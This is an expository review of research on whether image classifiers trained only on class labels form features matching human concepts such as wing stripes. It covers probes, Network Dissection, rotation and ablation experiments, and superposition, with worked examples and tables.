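# Do Neural Networks Trained Only on Class Labels Learn Human-Interpretable Concepts?

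## What would it mean for a network to learn a concept that nobody labelled?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on photographs, each labelled with the right name. A photograph of a cactus wren is labelled only "cactus wren". Audubon's *Cactus Wren*, an entry in an online field guide, distinguishes the bird from other desert birds by its bold bars, stripes and spots and its white eyebrow. The labels don't mention these markings. But a network that becomes good at telling wrens from thrashers must be using something in the pixels, and wing stripes are an obvious candidate. Does some feature inside the network come to represent "striped wings", even though nobody labelled the stripes?

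A photograph's class label is the single name attached to it. An attribute is a property that people have defined and annotated, such as "has a black beak". A concept is any property that a person would recognise and could name, whether or not anyone has annotated it.

### From pixels to a species name

A neural network computes in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and passes it through a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. In image networks, a unit is often a channel, which repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture. A feature is any quantity the network computes from its input this way, whether in one unit or across several. The last part of the network, the head, turns features into a prediction. To classify 200 species, it produces 200 scores, which the softmax function converts into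 probabilities that add up to one.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy. For one photograph, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cactus wren, a network that gives that class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. Because the loss depends only on p, two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one relies on wing stripes and the other on the cactus in the background. Alain and Bengio pointed out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) that cross-entropy pushes the last layer directly towards features that a linear rule can separate into classes, while any such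 separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

Features are usually real numbers. A designer can make them discrete by dividing the range into a few equal bins and passing on only the bin number. One bit per feature allows two values, which can be read as yes and no, and four bits allow sixteen.

The simplest classifier for such features is a decision stump, which compares one feature with one threshold ("is unit 12 above 0.5?"). A decision tree connects stumps in branches, so that the result of each test determines the next test, until a branch ends in a class. Unlike a stump, a linear head uses a weighted sum of all the features.

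### Decodable, matched by one feature, used

Suppose the network now classifies wrens accurately, and someone says it has learned what a striped wing is. This could mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a simple model could recover it from the network's features. The standard test is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the trained network, collects one layer's features for many photographs, and fits a linear classifier to predict "striped wings" from them, with annotations that were not used to train the network. The classifier's score on new photographs shows how well the layer's features separate striped wings from unstriped ones. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

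A high probe score needs a baseline, though. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for handwritten digits before any training, the test error fell from 8% to 2% on random features alone. So a good score does not establish that training on class labels produced the information. A probe may also detect a related property instead of the concept itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by detecting word frequency, which correlates with them. Similarly, a probe for striped wings may be detecting wrens instead.

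A stronger claim is that one feature corresponds to the concept: a single unit, or a single value of a discrete feature, that is on when the wings have stripes and off when they do not. Checking this takes a measure of agreement. Take 100 photographs, 20 of which show striped wings, and a unit that is active on 25 of the 100, including 15 of the striped ones. Its precision, the share of its activations that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of striped wings that it catches, is 15/20 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

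F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Plain accuracy would overstate how well the unit detects stripes. The unit agrees with the annotation on 85 photographs, but a dead unit, which never becomes active, would agree on 80. The dead unit detects no stripes, so its F1 is zero.

A linear probe can decode a concept perfectly even when no single unit corresponds to it. Let s be 1 for striped wings and 0 otherwise, let r be 1 for a red head and 0 otherwise, and suppose one unit computes s + r and another computes s − r. Adding the two and halving the result gives s exactly, so a linear probe scores 100%. But the first unit has the value 1 both for a striped bird without red and for a red bird without stripes, and the second has the value 0 both for a bird with neither and for a bird with both, so no threshold on either unit picks out the striped birds. A linear head can therefore identify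 them, but a decision stump, which thresholds a single unit, cannot. This is the intuition behind putting a decision tree on top of a network. Conversely, if one unit does match the concept, a probe can decode it by putting all its weight on that unit.

Neither claim settles whether the network uses the feature to decide. Testing that requires an intervention, such as switching the feature off or replacing its value with one from another picture, to see whether the predicted species changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on one model. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a set of features for each patch. They then copied a patch's features from a picture with two shapes into the network's run on a picture with one. In the middle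 layers, copying the features of a shape that both pictures contained changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count from such patches poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying its features did not change the answer.

We can't infer from one model and a synthetic dataset how often this happens in a bird classifier, but the gap also appears outside counting. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

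Several philosophers hold that a network represents a concept only if it uses the information about that concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. He treats whether that part is a single unit as a further question. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's criteria for language models also include a use condition. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation across several fields, says that information in a brain may explain nothing about behaviour if no other part of the system receives it, even if a hypothetical decoder could read it. Much of the evidence on class-label training would not meet these strict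 standards, because it consists of probe scores and matches between units and attributes.

### Where the human attributes come from

To test whether a feature matches "striped wings", researchers need photographs with striped wings marked. Such datasets exist because computer vision researchers wanted attributes for other reasons. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) proposed making description the goal of recognition instead of naming, so that a system could report a "spotty dog" or describe an unknown animal as hairy and four-legged. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009), used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images, only a description. People supplied the attributes in both projects.

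Four datasets matter most for what follows.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Attributes | Attribute values belong to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aPascal | 20 kinds of object, animal and vehicle | 12,695 | 64 | each pictured object |
| aYahoo | 12 further kinds | 2,644 | the same 64 | each pictured object |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | 50 animals | 37,322 | 85 | each class |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | 312 | each image |

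Farhadi and colleagues built the first two by paying online workers to mark shapes ("is 3D boxy"), parts ("has wheel") and materials ("is furry"). Pairs of annotators agreed on 81% to 84% of the labels, so even a feature that captured an attribute perfectly would disagree with the labels fairly often. The 64 attributes also don't fully determine the class. A cat and a dog can have the same list, and a simple statistical classifier given the true attributes identified aPascal classes with only 74% accuracy.

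Farhadi and colleagues chose the aYahoo classes to resemble those in aPascal while breaking up its correlations. In aPascal, nearly everything with wheels is also metallic, and the correlation between the two attributes is 0.71. In aYahoo, which includes carriages, it is 0.17. Yet when they trained detectors for "wheel" and "metallic" on aPascal and ran them on aYahoo, the detectors' predictions still correlated at 0.56. The detectors mixed up the two concepts even though they were trained on attribute labels, and a network trained only on class labels has less information for telling them apart.

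AwA2's attribute values describe species rather than individual photographs. Lampert and colleagues took its 50 animals and 85 attributes from an older table of how strongly people associate each property with each animal. Xian, Lampert and colleagues later collected new, freely licensed photographs for the same table in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017). Every zebra photograph therefore has the same values, even one that shows only a head, and some attributes, such as "smelly" and "nocturnal", are hardly visible in any photograph. Because the values are the same for a whole species, AwA2 is a lenient test of decodability. Once a network can name the animal, a linear rule can reproduce any yes-or-no version of an attribute by giving weight one to each class that has it and zero to the rest, even if no feature responds specifically to stripes.

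CUB-200-2011 comes closest to the opening example. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) took its 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, as described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. All are visual, and online workers judged them for each image. Wah and colleagues acknowledged that such judgements contain more error and personal opinion than species names do.

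### Judging a learner on what it never saw

Annotation on this scale is expensive. *Automatic Discovery, Association Estimation and Learning of Semantic Attributes* (Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen, 2017) observed that domain experts or large numbers of annotators usually have to supply both the list of attributes and the links between attributes and classes, which keeps attribute-based models from being used on large datasets. *COCO Attributes* gathered 3.5 million annotations for 180,000 objects, and needed a special labelling procedure to make even that affordable. Class labels are much cheaper. If networks learned useful attributes from class labels alone, nobody would need to pay for attribute labels, and training networks directly on attribute labels would be much less appealing.

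The search for unlabelled concepts also has a scientific motive. *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes* (Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2021) mentions botanists, who identify plants using keys based on features such as leaf shape or fruit texture, and palaeographers, who date a manuscript or assign it to a scribe by the forms of its letters. Such features let experts discuss why a specimen is classified as it is. The paper defines finding them as a learning problem. The final version, *Weakly Supervised Discovery of Semantic Attributes* (Ali, Galanti and colleagues, 2022), was published at a conference on causal learning.

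In this problem, every image x has a class y(x) and a list of yes-or-no attributes f(x). The attributes must be "evidence-based", meaning that some function can compute them from the image, and "distinctive", meaning that simple rules lead from them to the class. Only a limited number are present in any one image. The learner receives images with their classes but never sees f(x), or even the names or number of the attributes. It must produce a classifier with discrete features inside. An examiner then compares those features with the hidden attributes on test images and computes a fidelity score from the best F1 match for each. Ali and colleagues also consider how well the learner classifies images, but rank this second.

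This examination tests only one of the three claims, the one about single features. It does not count a concept that only a weighted combination of units would reveal, and it includes no intervention to test whether the head relies on the matching feature. The datasets also do not fully fit the definition. Ali and colleagues say they want attributes of individual images, which AwA2 does not have, and the 74% accuracy on aPascal suggests that its attributes are not fully distinctive. They also concede that the problem is ill-posed in general, because different sets of attributes can lead to the same classes.

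"Labels alone" also needs a qualification, because Ali and colleagues started with a feature extractor already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard subset has 1,000 classes with about 1,000 images each. This is common practice, and it adds no attribute annotation, since ImageNet's labels are class labels too. But it means the network has seen far more than the birds or animals in the dataset being studied. *Zero-Shot Learning* lists 7 of the 12 aYahoo classes among ImageNet's 1,000, including wolf, zebra and mug. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet's, so a test photograph may have been in the original network's training set.

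A feature for stripes in a network trained on AwA2 may therefore come from ImageNet's zebras. Ali and colleagues gave their method and its simplified versions the same ImageNet starting point, so the comparison among them is fair. But the comparison doesn't include the ImageNet network itself, scored on the same attributes without further training, so it can't show how much of any score was there before the new training began.

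## Do recognisable features appear in ordinary networks trained to classify?

Some units in networks trained on ImageNet respond to recognisable things such as dogs, wheels or lamps, but many respond to nothing anyone could name. The proportion of recognisable units depends heavily on how one counts. Researchers have been studying the internals of such networks since at least 2014, and Ali and colleagues started from one of these networks.

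Most early experiments used AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, whose units are channels, followed by three layers that combine the results into class scores.

### Objects in a network that learned only scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with the same AlexNet-style architecture. One was trained on ImageNet's object labels, and the other on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 scene categories, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery". The scene network is the clearer test because its training labels named no objects.

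For each unit, Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated it most. They covered small patches of each image in turn to find the region responsible, then showed these regions to online workers. The workers described the concept the regions had in common, marked the regions that didn't fit, and assigned the concept to one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. For about 60% of the units in each layer, the concept fitted more than 75% of the regions.

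Early layers of both networks responded mostly to lines and colours, and later layers to objects and scenes. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different type of lamp. The scene network had more units that detected objects than the ImageNet network, although only the ImageNet network was trained with object labels. But 115 of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training was incomplete, or that these units represent textures and parts that complement the objects.

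The network may have formed units for lamps, rather than other objects, because lamps are common in its pictures or because they help to tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations on 8,220 fully annotated scene photographs. They counted how often each object occurred and, as a measure of its usefulness, for how many scene categories it was the most informative object. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with usefulness.

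The result suggests that the labels influence which features a network forms. If frequency mattered most, any large set of photographs might produce the same features, whatever the labels. Bedrooms and offices both have walls, so a wall does little to distinguish them. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues deleted pieces of a picture for as long as the network still recognised the scene. The remaining parts of bedroom pictures included the bed in 87% of cases and a wall in only 28%. By the same logic, a bird classifier should form features for markings that separate the species on its list, but is less likely to form one for feathers, which all birds have. Frequency and usefulness overlap, since an object has to appear fairly often to be useful, so a correlation across object types can't fully separate the two explanations.

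### Attributes and parts in networks that learned objects

Does a network that learns object names pick up the properties of objects too? Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, used 9,600 ImageNet pictures with annotations for 25 attributes, including "furry", "striped" and "wooden". They ran the pictures through an AlexNet trained only on object classes and recorded all of its roughly 660,000 activations, one for every channel at every position. Then they fitted a linear probe for each attribute:

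minimise Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − lᵢ)², subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ μ

Here xᵢ is the list of activations for picture i, lᵢ is 1 if the picture has the attribute and 0 if not, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A tight limit μ forces most weights to exactly zero. The activations with nonzero weights show where in the network the attribute can be read.

On new pictures, the probes reached an average AUC of 89%. The AUC is the chance that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher score than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 50%. On 20 of the attributes, the network's activations gave 89.0%, compared with 80.8% for an earlier system that used hand-designed colour and shape features.

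This is good evidence that the attributes are decodable, but it falls well short of showing that the network has a unit for "furry". On the pictures used for fitting, the probes scored 51% with about 3,000 activations, hardly better than guessing, and the score levelled off only at about 8,000, or 1.2% of all activations. Probes for attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", also used overlapping activations, much as the detectors of Farhadi and colleagues failed to separate "wheel" from "metallic". The probes could also use the output layer, whose 1,000 units are the class scores, and this layer contributed more than any other after a correction for layer size. Part of the evidence for "furry" may therefore just be high scores for furry animals.

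Escorcia and colleagues also switched off the activations that the probes had selected. This reduced the network's accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random activations in each layer, with a gap of over 20% in some settings. Some gap is expected because probes select activations that vary with the picture, while many randomly chosen ones are nearly always zero. The differences between classes are stronger evidence. Removing the activations for "black", "brown" and "furry" most impaired recognition of the indri (a lemur) and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and did not impair recognition of bathtubs. That result is less impressive, though, if the removed activations included the class scores for those animals.

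Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, were more sceptical. They noted that earlier claims that networks learn parts such as wheels and heads rested mostly on a brief look at a few images. They tested an AlexNet against 105 annotated parts of 16 kinds of animals, vehicles and other objects, using a method that strongly favoured the network. They looked only inside the box drawn around each object, used pictures from the network's own training set, and fitted a correction that turned the rough location of a unit's response into a box around the part. They also searched for the best combination of units for each part, so a single unit did not have to detect it alone.

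Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured average precision, which reaches 100% if a detector finds every instance without false alarms. Of the 105 parts, 34 reached the pass mark of 30%. Heads, torsos and bicycle wheels scored well, while eyes, tails and feet scored badly. When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that the units find at least half of the instances, 71 parts passed. So the network often has units that respond to a part, but those units also respond to many other things.

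Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then asked what share of units respond to any part, annotated or not. Two annotators looked at each unit's ten strongest responses for each kind of object. On average, 7% of the units consistently responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The large majority didn't respond consistently to anything the annotators could identify. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The researchers suspect these share some cue that people don't notice. All three are where the object meets the ground, which may be relevant.

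The two studies counted differently, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the scene network's 141 object units. Zhou and colleagues looked for what the images that most strongly activated a unit had in common overall. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested units separately for each of 16 kinds of object, so a perfect detector of bird wings would count as a part unit for birds but probably fail for bottles and sofas.

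The units that matter for classification are easier to name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and found that, on average, nine of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer contributed clearly to the score of any one class. Of these, 40% were part units. Parts that mattered more for recognition were also better represented (a correlation of 0.65), which fits the earlier finding about objects in scenes. Size complicates this result, because larger parts were also better represented (0.70) and tended to matter more for recognition (0.87). Size and importance were correlated partly because the researchers measured a part's importance by blacking it out, and a torso covers much more of the picture than an eye.

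The AlexNet in these tests had extra supervision because, after training on ImageNet, it was also trained to detect objects using annotated boxes. But the boxes added little. Mean average precision over the 105 parts was 24.2% for this network, 23.2% for one trained only on ImageNet's class labels, and 18.1% for one trained on scene labels. A network thus tends to learn the components of what its labels name, which are whole objects for scene labels and parts of objects for object labels. For a bird classifier, those components would be crests and wing stripes.

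### Scoring the overlap between a unit and a concept

Asking people about every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which marks 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The pixels above the threshold form the unit's mask M, the pixels annotated with a concept form L, and the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

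IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If the dataset has a million pixels, the unit's mask covers 5,000 of them. Suppose lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and 1,000 of those lie inside the mask. The union then has 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 1,000/12,000 ≈ 0.083. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and label it with its best-scoring concept. This unit would therefore count as a lamp detector, even though 80% of its mask lies outside lamps.

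An IoU score converts to an F1 score by the formula F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The lamp unit has an F1 of 0.15, and the pass mark of 0.04 IoU corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. The pass mark is low partly because the task is hard. A unit that marks only the shade of every lamp loses most of the possible overlap, and because the mask is so small, no unit could score an IoU above 0.025 for a concept that covers a fifth of all pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than the total number of detectors.

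The vocabulary also limits the score, since a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden counts as matching no concept. The automatic labels were still reasonable in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, where human raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

An extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks down by type the units in this network that people could name:

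| Convolutional layer | Units | Units people could name | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The deeper VGG-16 network, also trained on scenes, shows a similar progression. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly different version of the score and found that the 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

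One VGG-16 unit responds to airplanes. None of the 365 scene classes used in training is "airplane", but five concern aviation, including "runway" and "hangar". The unit's IoU is only 0.09, but Bau and colleagues used it with a single threshold to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else). A unit can therefore outline a concept poorly and still detect fairly well whether it is present, which is the information that attribute lists, such as those for birds, record.

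The training task affects both the number and the type of detectors. In Bau and colleagues' 2017 comparison, networks trained on scene labels developed a larger number of distinct detectors than those trained on ImageNet's object labels. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. Retraining the same network from different random weights gave about the same number of detectors, so the count doesn't depend much on the starting weights.

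Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, which is the most relevant experiment for methods that start from an ImageNet network. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Others changed to detect something that looked similar. A unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. If the same holds for networks retrained on birds and animals, about half of their named features could be left over from ImageNet.

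### The rotation test

An earlier study had concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested whether such combinations would match as many concepts as single units do. They rotated the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures. The rotation used an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. The earlier example with s + r and s − r is, apart from a scale factor, a rotation of this kind in two dimensions.

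A rotation loses no information. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is the part up to this layer and g the part above it, then applying a rotation Q to f(x) and undoing it before applying g gives exactly the same predictions. But the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from scratch on both versions, and reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

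The match between units and concepts is therefore real. If it came only from the large vocabulary of concepts, any set of directions would match equally well. But the class labels do not require this alignment, because both versions have the same loss, so it must come from something else in the architecture or the training. Bau and colleagues saw a hint of this when they added batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's activity during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell markedly. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its features more easily as it learns.

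A linear head works equally well on either version, but a decision stump would rarely find a nameable concept in the rotated one.

### Switching units off

A unit that matches a concept might still not affect the network's decision. Bau and colleagues (2020) tested this on the scene-trained VGG-16 by setting chosen units to zero without retraining. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one worsened recognition of that class on the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new pictures.

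The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all units in place, the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When Bau and colleagues removed those four units, accuracy fell to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, but reduced accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept the top 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

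The same happened across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. An earlier ablation study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), had likewise found that removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy but sharply reduces accuracy on a few classes.

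Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a network uses recognisable features, as Freiesleben's definition requires. Units that were important to many classes also tended to match a concept better, so the readable units do contribute to classification. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect on the class and looked up the concepts afterwards. Zeroing the "snow" unit removes its whole response, including any response to things other than snow. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies on this unit to recognise ski resorts, but only makes it likely that it does so because the unit responds to snow.

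### Are newer and larger classifiers easier to read?

In 2017, Bau and colleagues found more distinct detectors in deeper networks. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of distinct detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 ranked first.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) instead tested whether people can predict what a unit will respond to, which requires no list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The study covered 767 units from nine models, with 30 people per unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million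 parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to read.

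Even the 80% overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two test images came from the extremes of each unit's response. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of activation, still far above a unit's normal level. Performance dropped sharply, and it dropped further at the 95th percentile. This also casts doubt on much of the earlier work, because a theme shared by a unit's 60 strongest images, or by its top 0.5% of positions, may reveal little about its activity on ordinary pictures. Those pictures matter most for a feature that is supposed to mean yes or no on every bird photograph.

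Human tests of this sort are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of image similarity. The model's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the model to predict which untested units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

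They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Every model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The best units were about equally readable in every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst units. Wider layers had more readable units. Bau and colleagues likewise found many more detectors when they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, though widening it further added few.

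Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over ImageNet. Readability jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, which are easy to recognise and slightly useful, and later replaces them with complex ones. If so, a high readability score partly reflects simplicity. The units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of them responded to colour, so this measure needs an untrained baseline, as probes do.

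Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find nameable units in only part of the layer in supervised networks. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units near the output of an InceptionV3 network, using the SUN2012 scene dataset. It confirmed labels such as "crosswalk" and "ceiling fan" for 32 units, and 29 of those also passed a statistical test. To be confirmed, a unit had to respond to at least 80% of images of the concept, which tests only recall. One confirmed unit, "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of snowy mountains but also to 53% of other images. In a collection where one picture in 50 shows a snowy mountain, fewer than 4% of the images it responded to would show one.

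A unit's name can also depend on the naming method. *Network Dissection* labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports a similar case in a vision transformer, where older methods label a unit "brush" and the new method labels it "bristles of various colors". "Brush" is close to a class label, while bristles would be a feature that brushes share with other things.

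Vision transformers also differ from the older networks in where their interpretable units are. In blind ratings of 640 examples per layer, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the early and late layers easier to interpret than the middle ones, where features responded to things such as vanishing points or the narrow gap between two objects. Raters also found single units less interpretable in every layer than features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents a layer's activity as combinations of many rarely active features.

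## Does one unit stand for one concept, or is each concept spread over many?

In ordinary image classifiers, a weighted sum of several units captures most concepts better than the best single unit does. But the units that match a concept best on their own also tend to get the largest weights in the sum, so concepts are rarely spread evenly over a whole layer.

### A layer in which no unit means "striped"

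Take the earlier pair of units that mix two concepts, with yellow in place of the red head. Call the units A and B, and add 1 to every value of B so that none is negative:

| Bird | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| plain, not yellow | 0 | 1 |
| plain, yellow | 1 | 0 |
| striped, not yellow | 1 | 2 |
| striped, yellow | 2 | 1 |

(A + B − 1)/2 is 1 for striped birds and 0 for the others, and (A − B + 1)/2 does the same for yellow birds. As before, no threshold on either unit alone separates striped birds from plain ones, or yellow birds from the rest.

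A linear head works just as well when concepts are spread over several units, as with the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. If the ideal score for some species is 4 × striped + 2 × yellow, the head gets exactly that score from 3A + B − 1.

A mixed unit can still look like a concept detector. If the four kinds of bird are equally common, the test "A is at least 1" selects every striped bird, and two-thirds of the birds it selects are striped, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The same test also has an F1 of 0.80 for "yellow".

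A layer that carries more concepts than it has units must mix them, which researchers call superposition. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to the values of two units, yellow adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a crest adds (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are 120 degrees apart. A concept's score is the sum of the two unit values, each multiplied by the matching number in that concept's direction. A bird with only stripes scores 1 for stripes and −0.5 for each of the others. A striped yellow bird scores 0.5 for stripes, 0.5 for yellow and −1 for a crest, so a threshold of zero gives the right answer for all three concepts in both cases. If a bird has all three properties, the contributions cancel and it looks like a bird with none. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once, which Ali and colleagues also assume about their hidden attributes.

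### How many units does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that concepts are spread over several channels because a layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while the Broden dataset has 1,197 concepts. This rules out one channel per concept only if the network represents all those concepts, so they also ran an experiment. For each concept, they picked the best single channel in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and separately fitted a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer. They then compared how well each method outlined the concept in new pictures and how well it detected whether a picture contained the concept.

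In the last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel at outlining 76% of concepts and at recognizing 88%. The true share for recognition is probably higher, because 103 of the 133 concepts that the combination recognized less well had at most 20 training pictures, too few to fit 256 weights reliably.

For most types of concept, recognition stopped improving at about 50 channels, but scenes needed only about 15. Outlining worked best with eight channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

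Like any probe, a fitted combination of channels may form a concept that the network itself never forms. But from the third layer on, a channel's weight in the combination correlated significantly with how well it performed alone for about 80% of concepts, so the combinations mostly build on channels that already match the concept. Training with labels also seems to concentrate each concept in fewer channels, since combining channels improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

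Fong and Vedaldi also found channels that are shared by several concepts. One responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable because there are 682 concepts with outlines and only 256 channels. But this channel may represent a single concept, "torso of a farm animal", that is missing from the list.

Properties more like bird markings can also be read from whole layers. In *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021) used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two sets of 1,000 clothing pictures. One set covered ten colours and the other covered ten patterns, including "striped" and "leopard". They averaged each channel over the picture and gave a new picture the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

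| Block of the network | Colour accuracy | Pattern accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

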